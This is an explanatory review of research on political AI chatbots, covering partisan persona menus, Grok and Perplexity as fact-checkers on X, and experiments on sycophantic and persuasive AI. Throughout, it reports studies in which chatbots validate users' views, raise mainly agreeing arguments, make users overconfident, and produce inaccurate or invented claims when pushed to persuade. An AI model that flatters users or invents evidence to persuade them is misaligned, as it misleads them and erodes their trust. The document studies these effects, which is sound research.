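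In *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*, Hall suggests that people favour neutral answers on reflection but are drawn in the moment to a chatbot that tells them what they want to hear. If so, a survey and a menu would measure different preferences, and users might choose partisan personas less often if asked while calm than if asked halfway through an argument.

Some evidence also suggests that neutrality attracts users. Instructing models to be neutral modestly raised Republicans' interest in using them again, according to the abstract of the Westwood survey in Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025). But Republicans only stated this interest in a survey, and it was probably easier to raise because most of the models had already seemed left-wing to them.

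### Grok and Perplexity on X

Users of the social network X can choose between AI fact-checkers by publicly tagging Grok or Perplexity, an AI search service, under a post and asking whether it is true. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) covers all 1.67 million such requests made in English between February and September 2025. The people who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the opposite was true of those who asked Perplexity.

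X has many conservative users, but that alone can't explain the difference, since both bots answered on the same site. Some of the difference may reflect who had heard of Perplexity. Still, the split looks like partisan choice, and it arose without a menu of viewpoints. He and colleagues describe Perplexity as the more neutral bot. If that is right, many Republicans passed over a fairly neutral option for one with a reputation for favoring their side.

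Grok's reputation may not have matched its answers. When Hall and his colleagues tested models released by late summer 2025, Americans who didn't know which model they were reading rated Grok as the most left-wing of the major ones. Republicans were turning to Grok on X at the time. People seem to have chosen Grok more for its owner, Elon Musk, or its image as an opponent of "woke" AI than for its answers. Grok may have changed since then. Stray and colleagues found that Grok 4.1 was the only one of five models whose default answers didn't lean liberal overall.

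The choice affected what people read. When both bots rated the same post, they agreed 52.6% of the time, and in 13.6% of cases one called the claim true and the other called it false. On a sample of 100 posts, each bot agreed with human fact-checkers a little over half the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64% of the time.

An AI's name also affected whether people accepted its answers. Renault and colleagues showed 1,592 Americans fact-checks, which on average made their beliefs more accurate. Republicans and Democrats responded differently when told that a fact-check came from Grok, but not when told that it came from Perplexity. A bot's politics played only a small role in He and colleagues' study, perhaps because their bots were new and had no famous owner, so participants had little reason to feel loyal or hostile to them. A persona called "the conservative view"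 might therefore affect trust less than one endorsed by a politician, which matters if companies follow Hall's suggestion of linking personas to well-known political figures.

On X, users from both parties were more likely to ask Grok to check posts by Republicans, so Republicans weren't simply using it to expose their opponents' errors. Some Republicans may have wanted support for a post they liked, but by asking they still risked hearing that it was false.

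### AI as a neutral source

Some researchers hoped that people would accept AI as a neutral source just because it isn't human. Zoizner, Matthes and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI-Attributed News Challenge Partisan News Selection?*, tested this on 2,011 Americans. Participants saw five pairs of invented social media posts attributed to Fox News, MSNBC, CBS News or a fictitious outlet called "AI News", which supposedly worked without human intervention. Half of the participants chose the post in each pair that they trusted more, and half chose the one they would rather read.

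| Source of the post | Chosen as more trustworthy | Chosen to read |
|---|---|---|
| Outlet on the participant's side | 64% | 58% |
| AI News | 41% | 45% |
| Outlet on the other side | 40% | 42% |

People treated the AI outlet, AI News, much like an opposing outlet. Some of its disadvantage against like-minded outlets came from the headlines, because AI News carried some that favoured the opposing party and partisan outlets never did. After adjusting for this, Zoizner and colleagues estimated that like-minded outlets led AI News by 15 percentage points for trust and 8 for reading. Even participants who generally trusted AI rated AI News no better than an opposing outlet.

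CBS News, which represented a neutral human source, did better than AI News, so people's reluctance was about machine-written news rather than neutrality. Participants also trusted neutral headlines about as much as headlines that favoured their own party.

When articles were labelled as AI-written, participants still trusted those from outlets on their own side more, but they were no longer keener to read them. People who open a viewpoint menu have already chosen to talk to an AI, so this dislike of AI-written news probably matters less there. But an operator can't expect users to see the default answer as neutral just because a computer wrote it.

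### How much a neutral option would change

Most users choosing between two partisan bots pick the one that shares their politics, but many do not. If half the users in He and colleagues' experiment had been liberals and half conservatives, about 77% would have picked the bot on their own side, a little above the 70% implied by Hart and colleagues' figure for political topics. The difference between liberals and conservatives is less certain than this overall preference. In Frimer and colleagues' studies, the two groups were about equally keen to avoid each other's views, so the larger share of liberals choosing their own side's bot may be due more to the outlets on the two lists than to the users themselves.

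A neutral bot would probably lower the share of people who pick a bot that agrees with them, since people rate balanced answers nearly as highly as friendly ones. The effect would depend on who switched. Suppose 40 of those 100 partisans chose the neutral bot instead. If they came proportionally from those who had picked agreeing and opposing bots, 46 people would still choose agreement and 14 would choose opposition. But the conservatives who picked the left bot may have wanted mainstream sources more than a challenge to their views, and a neutral bot would suit them better. If all 23 people who had picked an opposing bot switched, along with only 17 of the others, 60 would still choose agreement and none would use a bot that argues for the other side.

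The neutral bot is equally popular in both examples. In the second, users no longer hear from an opposing persona, so the bot's value depends entirely on how well it presents the opposing views. The balanced answers that Stray and colleagues tested would make up for some of that loss because they gave each side its own paragraph, but a default answer that merely avoided taking sides would not.

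## Whether hearing agreement hardens belief

The share of users who pick an agreeing persona matters only if agreement changes what they think. It could harden a view in several ways:

- **One-sided arguments.** A supporter of rent control who hears five new points in its favour and none against it will probably become surer of it.
- **Social validation.** She may feel more entitled to her view because somebody approves of it, even if she has learned nothing new. Like-minded groups may harden their members' views partly in this way, and a panel of agreeing bots could have a similar effect.
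- **Certainty without new evidence.** She may treat examples that the persona picked to fit her view as if they were independent tests of it.

If belief hardens mainly because of the arguments users hear, an operator can reduce the harm by having the persona mention the other side's facts. Those facts may not help much if the main cause is approval.

### Confirmation without information

Batista and Griffiths work out how certainty can grow without new evidence in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. They imagine a user who has seen some data, *d*₀, and gives each possible hypothesis *h* a probability, *p*(*h* | *d*₀). She tells the chatbot one of these hypotheses, *h*\*. An impartial chatbot would reply with a fresh example from the real world. A sycophantic one replies with an example, *d*₁, of the kind she would expect to see if *h*\* were true. Not knowing this, she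 updates her beliefs in the normal way:

*p*(*h* | *d*₀, *d*₁) ∝ *p*(*d*₁ | *h*) · *p*(*h* | *d*₀)

She raises the probability of each hypothesis in proportion to how well it predicted the example. Since the chatbot chose the example to fit *h*\*, repeating this makes her increasingly confident in *h*\*. But across users who start with the same beliefs and name different hypotheses, the average belief doesn't change.

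Suppose 100 users each give claim A a probability of 0.7 and claim B a probability of 0.3. If 70 of them name A to the chatbot and 30 name B, then after enough examples the 70 are almost certain of A and the 30 are almost certain of B. Their average belief in A is still about 0.7, so as a group they have learned nothing.

Batista and Griffiths tested whether agreement hardens belief by giving 557 people a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and tried to guess the rule, which was that all three numbers were even. In each of three rounds, they stated a guess and rated how likely it was to be right, from 0 to 100. Between rounds, GPT-5.1 showed them another sequence. If someone had guessed "increases by 2", 8-10-12 would confirm the guess and 2-8-14 would disconfirm it.

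| Sequences the chatbot showed | Found the rule | Change in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Chosen to fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Left to the chatbot | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Most people who saw random sequences still didn't find the rule, but their confidence fell, which suggests they knew they hadn't. People who saw confirming sequences did no better and grew more confident. Those sequences also obeyed the true rule, so the chatbot misled people without showing them anything false. A persona could therefore make its users overconfident even if everything it said was true.

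Some of these differences are uncertain. The gap in discovery between confirming and contradicting sequences could be due to chance, and 16% of the random group gave no final confidence rating, compared with 2% of the confirming group. The task was also about even numbers, which few people have strong feelings about. More importantly for menus, participants had no particular reason to think that the chatbot was choosing examples to suit them, whereas users can tell from a persona's label that its arguments will favour one side.

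### Political attitudes after a short chat

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on chatbot agreement about political topics, with 3,285 people. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the first, in which 1,083 Americans talked briefly with GPT-4o. One group discussed gun control with a version instructed to validate their views, another with a version instructed to question them, and a third with a version given no added instructions. A control group talked about owning cats and dogs.

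*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that people who talked to a chatbot that validated their views became 2.68 percentage points more extreme and 4.04 points more certain than the control group. A chatbot that questioned people's views made them 2.28 points less extreme. GPT-4o without instructions didn't make people significantly more extreme, although the researchers had expected it to.

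With *a* at +2.68 and *o* at −2.28, the formula for a menu's average effect gives a break-even share of agreeing sessions of 46%. That is well below the share that would pick agreement in most of the experiments on choice. If 70% of sessions went to agreeing personas and the rest to opposing ones, the average session would add about 1.2 points of extremity.

That is a small amount, and multiplying it by the number of sessions in a year would be a mistake, because people were reacting to a single conversation and the tenth conversation in favour of gun control probably contains fewer new arguments than the first. The researchers also assigned people to chatbots, so the figures include people who would never have picked an agreeing one.

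Rathje and colleagues' third experiment separated the effects of facts from those of validation. Chatbots agreed or disagreed with people, either with or without giving facts about the topic. People ended up more extreme after agreement than after disagreement when the chatbots gave facts, but Iyer reports no difference when they gave none. Validation mainly affected how much people enjoyed the conversation.

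An operator could therefore have a friendly, sympathetic persona mention inconvenient facts without making it much less enjoyable. Users probably won't notice if the operator leaves those facts out. Rathje and colleagues found that people saw the validating chatbots as unbiased and the questioning ones as highly biased. Sharma and colleagues had found much the same with chatbots that searched one-sided documents.

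### Advice about one's own conduct

Agreement had a much larger effect when people asked whether they had behaved well. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments. In the first two, 1,605 Americans imagined being the person in a Reddit dispute whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised that person's behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a quarrel of their own in an eight-round chat with a model that either took their side or didn't.

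On a seven-point scale, people who heard endorsement felt more in the right than those who heard criticism, by 1.5 to 2 points in the imagined disputes and 1 point in their own quarrels. They were also less willing to apologise or make amends, by 1 to 1.5 points in the imagined disputes and half a point in the real ones. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had heard criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had heard endorsement.

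These experiments had no group that received neutral advice or no advice. Cheng and colleagues had found that people often took "neutral" replies as approval. Without such a comparison group, a one-point gap could mean that endorsement made people surer of themselves, that criticism made them less sure, or some of each. In the terms of the menu formula, the experiments estimate the difference between *a* and *o* but not the size of either.

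In one of the experiments, the researchers told some participants that a reply came from an AI and others that the same reply came from a person. People trusted the reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much. Endorsement had a larger effect on people who saw the adviser as objective, so a label such as "conservative" might weaken the effect by making a persona seem less objective. However, people may also have called the adviser objective because they liked its advice.

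Validation seems to matter more here than it did for gun control, since the user wants to know whether she did the right thing. But the endorsing replies were also less likely to mention the other person or how they might see the quarrel. This omission may explain part of the effect, just as missing facts did in the political experiments. Making the replies warmer and more humanlike didn't change how right people felt they were.

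### An agreeable adviser that moderates

Conlon and Schwardmann report the opposite result in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. About 1,500 Americans each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much money to give a stranger, how much to invest in a fund, and how strongly to support a policy that would raise household incomes by $5,000 but cause 10% inflation. Most of the decisions involved real money.

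Participants first said which way they were leaning on each decision. They then made some decisions without a chat and others after talking for up to four minutes with either an ordinary chatbot or a more sycophantic one. The sycophantic chatbot had an extra instruction to help participants feel confident in their leaning. Half the chats used GPT-5.2 and half used GPT-4o. A suggested opening message, which participants could edit, told the chatbot which way they leaned.

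The researchers listed 201 arguments for and against the choices and had another model, Claude Sonnet 4, record which ones came up in each chat. The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if that argument supported the user's leaning. On average, 62% of the arguments it raised were on the user's side.

Even so, the ordinary chatbot moderated people's choices. Without a chat, people who leaned in opposite directions made choices about 1.03 standard deviations (SD) apart. The chatbot narrowed that gap by 0.22 SD, or about a fifth, and both sides moved by similar amounts. The estimated effect was moderating in 25 of the 30 decisions. The only decision with even weak statistical evidence of polarisation was how much to pay for two bags of coffee.

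The more sycophantic chatbot was 59 points more likely to raise an argument that supported the user's leaning, and 77% of its arguments were on the user's side. It removed nearly all of the moderating effect, so choices were more polarised than with the ordinary chatbot. They were no more polarised than they would have been without a chat, because the added sycophancy didn't outweigh the other effects of the advice.

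Of 249 experts in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, 82.3% wrongly predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would polarise these decisions. Only six predicted both that it would moderate choices and that sycophancy itself would polarise them.

### Why a one-sided answer can moderate

Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot raised points people had overlooked. People have usually thought of more arguments for the side they favour, so an argument against it is more likely to be new to them.

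Suppose a tenant who supports rent control knows four arguments for it and none against. An ordinary chatbot gives her eight arguments, five for and three against, including the four she knows. She learns one new argument for rent control and three against, so her support weakens even though most of the answer agreed with her. If a more sycophantic chatbot gives her six for and two against, she learns two new arguments on each side and her view doesn't change. If all eight arguments are in favour, she learns four new ones for her side and her support grows.

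The numbers are invented, and real arguments differ in strength, but the first two cases have roughly the same balance of arguments as the two chatbots in the experiment. Critics fear that an agreeing persona would produce the third. A menu could therefore moderate or entrench its users depending on whether its personas volunteer a few good points for the other side.

Other results support this explanation. On questions with a right answer, the ordinary chatbot reduced people's errors by 0.12 SD, so it wasn't just making their choices more random. The share of supporting arguments also predicted the effect on choices better than flattery did. This fits Rathje and colleagues' finding that one-sided facts did more than validation to make people extreme.

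The results for certainty are less reassuring. People felt surer of their final choices after talking to the ordinary chatbot, by 0.14 SD on questions with a right answer and 0.12 SD on the others. The more sycophantic version raised certainty further while improving accuracy less, which is close to what Batista and Griffiths would predict. Greater certainty isn't quite entrenchment, because people can become surer of a choice after moving away from their original leaning. With the ordinary chatbot, people didn't become more confident that the right answer lay on the side they first favoured.

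### Whether people want more agreement

Conlon and Schwardmann also checked whether people's preferences would lead them to more polarising advice. After each chat, participants rated the chatbot and said whether they wanted the same one for a later decision, knowing that their choice might count. They rated the more sycophantic version slightly less useful and enjoyable than the ordinary one, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again. These differences are tiny, but they give an operator no reason to make a chatbot more sycophantic.

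Participants didn't ask for AI advice more often on the decisions where it polarised them. People who used AI at least weekly moderated their choices more than people who used it less often. The researchers also sent the opening messages to 54 other models. All 54 favoured the user's side, but about two thirds did so less than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment. There was no clear trend towards more sycophancy since 2024.

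In the other experiments, people preferred the agreeing chatbot. Cheng and colleagues' participants were 13% more likely to say they would return to it, and Rathje and colleagues' participants chose it over one that challenged them. But those experiments compared agreement with criticism or disagreement, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann's participants compared an agreeable chatbot with an even more agreeable one. People may like a chatbot that supports them without wanting it to agree with everything. If so, a persona that shares the user's view and admits the view's weak points shouldn't lose many users to a more flattering one.

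### How the experiments fit together

Much of the apparent conflict comes from what each experiment compared agreement with.

| Experiment | Agreeing version | Comparison | Result of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batista and Griffiths | Examples that fit the user's guess | Random examples | Fewer found the rule, and confidence rose |
| Rathje and colleagues | Instructed to validate political views | Chat about pets | Extremity up 2.68 points |
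| Cheng and colleagues, real quarrels | Endorsed the user's conduct | Criticism of the user's conduct | Felt 1 point more in the right, out of 7 |
| Conlon and Schwardmann, ordinary chatbot | 62% of arguments on the user's side | No chat | Gap between choices down 0.22 SD |
| Conlon and Schwardmann, more sycophantic chatbot | 77% of arguments on the user's side | No chat | No clear change |

An agreeing answer can leave someone with more extreme beliefs than a challenging answer would, but more moderate beliefs than no answer would. Conlon and Schwardmann's result therefore doesn't contradict Cheng and colleagues' result, since Conlon and Schwardmann didn't test a critical chatbot and Cheng and colleagues didn't test people who received no advice.

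The two studies with a comparison group that got no advice on the topic also had similar results for ordinary chatbots. In Rathje and colleagues' study, GPT-4o without special instructions didn't significantly raise extremity on gun control. In Conlon and Schwardmann's, the ordinary chatbot made people more moderate on most of the 30 decisions. When chatbots were instructed to agree, Rathje and colleagues' made people more extreme but Conlon and Schwardmann's did not, possibly because nearly a quarter of its arguments still supported the other side.

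The topic probably matters too. A person deciding how much to save can change her mind without embarrassment, and she may not have thought about the question before. Someone with a settled view on gun control has probably heard the main objections already, so she probably learns less from a few contrary points. Conlon and Schwardmann themselves warn that agreement could do more harm on topics closer to people's identities. Menus are meant for those topics, so Rathje and colleagues' result is the better guide to the effects of a persona that simply validates its user.

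Hearing agreement seems to have a fairly weak effect on political positions in a single conversation, since participants in Eder and colleagues' study changed their positions less with agreeing bots than with opposing ones. It may affect certainty somewhat more, since Rathje and colleagues reported effects of 4.04 points on certainty and 2.68 on extremity.

### Months of agreeable media

The AI experiments lasted minutes, while a menu user might hear from the same persona for months. Research on social media covers longer periods. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment with 23,377 users, run with Facebook's owner, Meta, during the 2020 American election. For three months, the researchers cut content from like-minded sources in some users' feeds by about a third.

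Those users saw more content from the other side and less uncivil language. But their attitudes did not change measurably on any of eight measures, including ideological extremity, affective polarisation and belief in false claims.

This is good evidence that moderately reducing agreeable content doesn't quickly change people's politics. The content may still have influenced them earlier, because people who have heard one side for years may keep their views when they hear a little less of it. A feed also mixes politics with family photographs, whereas a persona directly answers the user's question.

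Effects may also vary by issue. *The Conditional Echo Chamber* (2026), a University of Chicago thesis, combined repeated surveys of the same Americans with more than a million tweets by members of Congress. Following like-minded sources on Twitter predicted more polarised attitudes on economic inequality, but not on racism, immigration or climate change. Inequality was the only issue on which the two parties' language was already far apart and still diverging. People chose which sources to follow, so other differences between them could explain the pattern.

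### Measuring the effect on people who would choose it

Random assignment shows the average effect of an agreeing persona on everyone, but with a menu, the people who use it are mainly those who want it. Suppose 70 out of 100 users would choose an agreeing persona, and it wouldn't change their views. The other 30 would avoid it, but would become 5 points more extreme if they had to use it. An experiment that assigned the persona at random would find an average effect of +1.5 points, but the persona would have no effect if users chose from a menu. An experiment can also underestimate the effect on people who choose an agreeing persona, if they are the ones it affects most.

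Comparing people who chose agreement with people who didn't wouldn't solve the problem, because they probably differed to begin with. De Benedictis-Kessner, Baum and colleagues (2019), in *Persuading the Enemy*, addressed this for partisan news with what they call the preference-incorporating choice and assignment design. Wittenberg, Baum and colleagues, in *Media Measurement Matters*, used it on 3,513 Americans in February 2018. It works like this:

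1. The researchers ask everyone which source they prefer: Fox News, the liberal channel MSNBC, or the Food Network, which stands for people who would rather not watch politics.
2. Participants do some unrelated tasks, so that their answer is less likely to influence what follows.
3. A random half of participants choose which source to read. The researchers randomly assign one of the three sources to everyone in the other half.
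4. Everyone reads two articles from their source and answers questions about their opinions. The political articles were about education policy, such as school vouchers, and the Food Network's were about grocery shopping.
5. Among people in the assigned half who prefer Fox, the researchers compare those who read Fox with those who read about groceries. The difference is the effect of Fox on people who would choose it. Comparing the MSNBC readers with the grocery readers in this group shows the effect of a source they would avoid.
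6. The half who chose freely show how often people pick the source they said they preferred, which lets the researchers check how far mistaken or insincere answers could distort the results.

De Benedictis-Kessner and colleagues found that partisan media can polarise both their regular audience and people who would normally avoid them. They also found that media from the opposing side can narrow the gap between the two audiences.

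Wittenberg and colleagues' results depended on how they measured preference. When they used people's stated preferences, the favoured channel had no detectable effect on its own side. The opposing channel moved people slightly towards its position, though the evidence for this was weak.

The researchers also had records of the news sites that most participants had visited in the previous month. People who mainly read liberal sites became more liberal after reading MSNBC and didn't move after reading Fox. People who mainly read conservative sites moved slightly to the right after reading Fox and didn't noticeably move after reading MSNBC. But when the researchers counted only visits to serious news, neither channel reliably changed the views of people who read mainly one side. Many of these groups were small, so the differences between them are uncertain.

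The stated preferences resemble a new user's first choice from a menu, and the browsing records resemble months of using the same persona. If that comparison holds, agreement may have little effect on new users and somewhat more on long-term ones. People for whom news made up the smallest share of their browsing moved towards whichever channel they read. Users with little interest in politics might therefore be the easiest for a persona to influence, though they are also the least likely to open the menu.

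An operator could run the same experiment with personas. It would ask users which persona they wanted, give half of them their choice, and randomly assign the others an agreeing persona, an opposing one or the default answer. The operator could then compare users who asked for an agreeing persona and got one with users who asked for one but got the default. This would show whether the menu hardens the views of the people most likely to use it to seek agreement.

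## What happens when an AI argues the other side

A single conversation with an AI that agrees with the user seems to make their political views only slightly more extreme, so occasionally talking to an opposing persona might be enough to undo the effect. This won't work if hearing the other side makes people hold their original views more strongly, as some well-known experiments suggested.

### The fear of backfire

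Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, gave 48 students summaries of two studies on the death penalty. One suggested that executions deter murder and the other that they don't. Half the students supported the death penalty and half opposed it, and both groups found the study on their own side more convincing, which psychologists call biased assimilation. Both groups also said their original views had grown stronger. Many readers took this as a sign of backfire, where evidence against a view makes people hold it more firmly.

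Biased assimilation can happen without backfire. A tenant might dismiss most of a study against rent control and still come away slightly less keen on the policy. The researchers also relied on the students' own estimates of how their views had changed instead of comparing ratings from before and after, so some students may have been describing how strongly they had felt all along.

In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, Guess and Coppock (2020) compared people who read different evidence in three large survey experiments on gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty. People moved slightly towards whatever evidence they read, even if they had started out against it. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, Wood and Porter (2019) tested factual corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 people and found no backfire on any of them.

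The main contrary evidence comes from Twitter. In *Exposure to Opposing Views on Social Media Can Increase Political Polarization*, Bail and colleagues (2018) paid regular users to follow a bot for a month. Each day it retweeted 24 messages from politicians, commentators and organisations on the opposing political side. Republicans who followed the liberal bot became more conservative. Democrats who followed the conservative bot became slightly more liberal, but that change could have been due to chance.

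What people read may explain the difference. Politicians mostly tweet for their own supporters, so a stream of their tweets makes opponents resentful without giving them much reason to reconsider. A persona based on politicians' speeches, as Hall suggested, might have the same effect as the Twitter bot if it copied the politicians' tone as well as their positions.

### Opposing news in daily life

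In early 2018, Levy offered American Facebook users subscriptions to either liberal or conservative news outlets, chosen at random. As he reports in *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization* (2021), the people who got outlets from the other side read more of that side's news and felt a little less hostile to the opposing party. Their political opinions didn't measurably change. Facebook's algorithm also limited what they saw, because it was less likely to show people posts from subscribed outlets that opposed their views.

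In September 2020, Broockman and Kalla tested longer exposure by paying regular Fox News viewers $15 an hour to watch up to seven hours of CNN a week. *Consuming Cross-Cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes* (2024) reports that these viewers learned about events that Fox had hardly covered, such as other countries' success in controlling Covid, and moderated some of their views. Most of the effect had disappeared two months later, by which time the payments had stopped and most viewers had returned to their old habits.

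Neither experiment found a backfire effect, but they suggest that a user who tries an opposing persona for a few weeks and then returns to one that shares her views will keep little of the change. What she learns may also come mainly from facts her usual sources leave out, which was the argument for consulting an opponent when sources are biased by omission.

### AI advocates in three elections

Two months before the 2024 American election, Hause Lin, David Rand and colleagues had 2,306 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with an AI that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. They ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. They instructed the AI to be respectful, use facts and acknowledge the participant's views, and participants knew that it would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

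The table shows how far people moved, on a 100-point scale, towards a candidate they initially opposed. The figures come from Waldron (2026), *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*.

| Experiment | Participants | Shift among opponents (points) |
|---|---|---|
| United States, AI for Harris | 2,306 across both US versions | 3.9 |
| United States, AI for Trump | | 1.51 |
| Canada | 1,530 | About 10 |
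| Poland | 2,118 | About 10 |

The larger American shift was roughly four times the effect of traditional advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. The effects were still much smaller than in Canada and Poland, perhaps because almost every American already had an opinion of Trump. The largest shift was among about 500 people in Massachusetts who discussed a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, according to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*. Probably few of them had a settled view on the issue.

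Vargiu and Nai (2025) note in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that about a third of the effect remained a month later. People who talked to an AI that supported their own candidate became only slightly keener on that candidate.

These results allow a rough estimate of how often menu users could choose an agreeing AI before the menu made them more extreme on average. Rathje and colleagues' validating chatbot made people 2.68 points more extreme. If each point of movement towards the other candidate counts as one point less extremity, the two effects cancel out when 36% of sessions are with an agreeing AI, based on the AI that argued for Trump. That share rises to 59% for the AI that argued for Harris and 79% for a shift of 10 points. In earlier experiments, people choosing between two sides picked the one they agreed with around 70% to 77% of the time, so the menu would moderate its users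 only with effects as large as those in Canada and Poland. The estimate is rough because it combines results on gun control and elections, and treats every session without agreement as a debate with an opponent.

### Hidden advocates and a bot for the middle

Unlike Lin's participants, those in the *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* experiments (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) didn't know which side the AI was on. The researchers asked 299 Democrats and Republicans to act as a city's mayor and divide its remaining funds among education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. Participants then discussed their budget with GPT-3.5, which had liberal, conservative or neutral instructions.

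Democrats who talked to the conservative version of the AI took an average of 5.7 percentage points away from education and gave veterans 5.5 more. Republicans who talked to the liberal version took 6.6 points from public safety and gave education 5.0 more. Nearly half asked the AI for its opinion on the budget, so some may have treated it as a colleague rather than an opponent.

The participants also discussed obscure topics, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to end than a standard marriage. Here too, people often moved towards the AI's side even when it wasn't their party's. The effects may not last, since Fisher and colleagues measured opinions only straight after the conversation. It is also easier to change someone's mind about covenant marriage than about abortion.

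Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, tested a different persona, which argued for the middle. In December 2024, 811 Americans rated their support for aid to Ukraine from 1 (stop it) to 7 (do whatever it takes to win), then chatted with GPT-4o for six minutes. One version used arguments suited to each person's starting view to try to move them towards 4 (keep aid at its current level). Walter instructed the control version to validate people's opinions and leave them more confident. He had excluded anyone who started at 4.

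The bot that argued for the middle position moved people 0.39 points closer to the midpoint of 4 than the bot that validated their views did. It reduced the gap between the average liberal and the average conservative from 1.86 points to 1.58, while the gap didn't change in the control group. Most people in both groups kept their original opinion. The bot arguing for the middle didn't push noticeably more people away from the midpoint than the validating bot did, so there was no sign of backfire.

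About a month later, Walter contacted the participants again under a different researcher's name so that they wouldn't connect the two surveys. Seventy per cent took part, and the difference between the groups was still statistically significant.

The control bot was close to an agreeing persona, so the experiment roughly compares a moderate persona with a sycophantic one. The moderate persona did better at moderating users' opinions, but its users enjoyed the conversation less and trusted the bot less, even though they said they had learned more. Its target was the middle of a seven-point scale, and moving someone there counts as success only if the middle is a good position to hold. Walter says he chose the middle as a neutral reference point, not because he thought current policy was right.

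### Why the arguments work

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest investigation of what makes chatbots persuasive. In the study, 76,977 UK adults each talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes. Compared with people who had no such conversation, participants moved an average of 9.4 points out of 100 towards the AI's position. Those who initially disagreed with it moved an average of 15.2 points.

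Of the techniques the researchers told the models to use, providing plenty of facts and evidence was the most effective. It moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the AI was simply told to be as persuasive as it could. Two techniques with a good reputation among campaigners did worse than that simple instruction: moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, a sympathetic conversation about personal experience. Across the techniques, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

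Tailoring the AI's arguments by giving it information about a participant, such as their starting opinion and the reasons for it, raised its effect by only 0.43 points on average. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that neither customised nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic message.

But in a conversation, an AI can respond to the user's own reasons even without a profile of her, because she can raise objections. Hackenburg and colleagues found conversations 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. Walter found no such advantage in his second experiment, on immigration, where a chatbot, a paid human persuader and a page of text were about equally persuasive.

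The amount of information may explain the difference. Walter's text contained all ten arguments, while the typical AI conversation covered four of them. In Hackenburg's experiments, the conversation had room for more. If information explains the difference, an opposing persona that gives one answer with many arguments could do nearly as well as one that debates the user for ten minutes. However, Walter's second experiment didn't include a group that received no arguments. Because he again left out people who started in the middle, some of the movement towards the middle would probably have happened anyway.

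Hackenburg and colleagues suggested that AI might outdo even elite human persuaders because it can produce so much information so quickly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) has since tested AI against random online workers, the top performers from a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters, including four world champions. It found that AI was more persuasive than the experts in text conversations.

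### The cost in accuracy

When an AI makes more claims, a smaller share of them may be true. Hackenburg and colleagues rated 81% of the AI's claims as accurate overall. But when they told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts and evidence, the accurate share was 62%, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimated that a chatbot combining all the most persuasive features would shift opponents' views by 26.5 points, with about 30% of its claims inaccurate. Rand told Scientific American that an AI repeatedly pressed for more evidence eventually runs out and starts making claims up.

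The false claims don't seem to be what persuades people. When the researchers told one model to use invented information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. An operator could therefore require an opposing persona to be truthful without making it much less convincing. But an operator who adjusts the persona to change as many minds as possible might make it less accurate without meaning to.

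In all three countries Lin studied, the AIs that supported right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than the AIs that supported left-leaning ones. He and colleagues found a similar difference between their left- and right-leaning fact-checking bots. A liberal who consults a conservative persona may therefore hear more falsehoods than a conservative who consults a liberal one, unless the operator checks both personas for accuracy.

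### What a label takes away

*How AI Sources Can Increase Openness to Opposing Views* (Lu, Tormala and Duhachek, 2025) found that people were more open to an opposing message when they thought it came from an AI, partly because they saw an AI as having less intention to persuade them. A menu of viewpoints could weaken this effect, because a user who selects a persona called "socialist" knows that it will argue for a side.

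In the closest test of such a label, DiGiuseppe and Robison had ChatGPT correct people's misconceptions about economics. Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the other party, and some of these also saw a picture of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from that party.

People's agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 without a warning, and by 0.86 points, or 28% less, with the stronger warning. Among those who began with strong views, 34% completely reversed them without a warning, compared with 22% with the stronger one. People who read the stronger warning wrote more and argued more, but the AI's arguments still had most of their effect. These people were also less willing to have an AI challenge their opinions again.

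So a label seems to make an opposing persona somewhat less persuasive, and perhaps makes users less likely to return to it, but the persona can still be useful. *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate* reports more encouraging results from an experiment with 3,231 people in the UK and the US. Counterarguments that used evidence instead of emotion made people more open to other views, as did respectful ones. It made no significant difference whether the argument came from a supporter of their own party or the other one.

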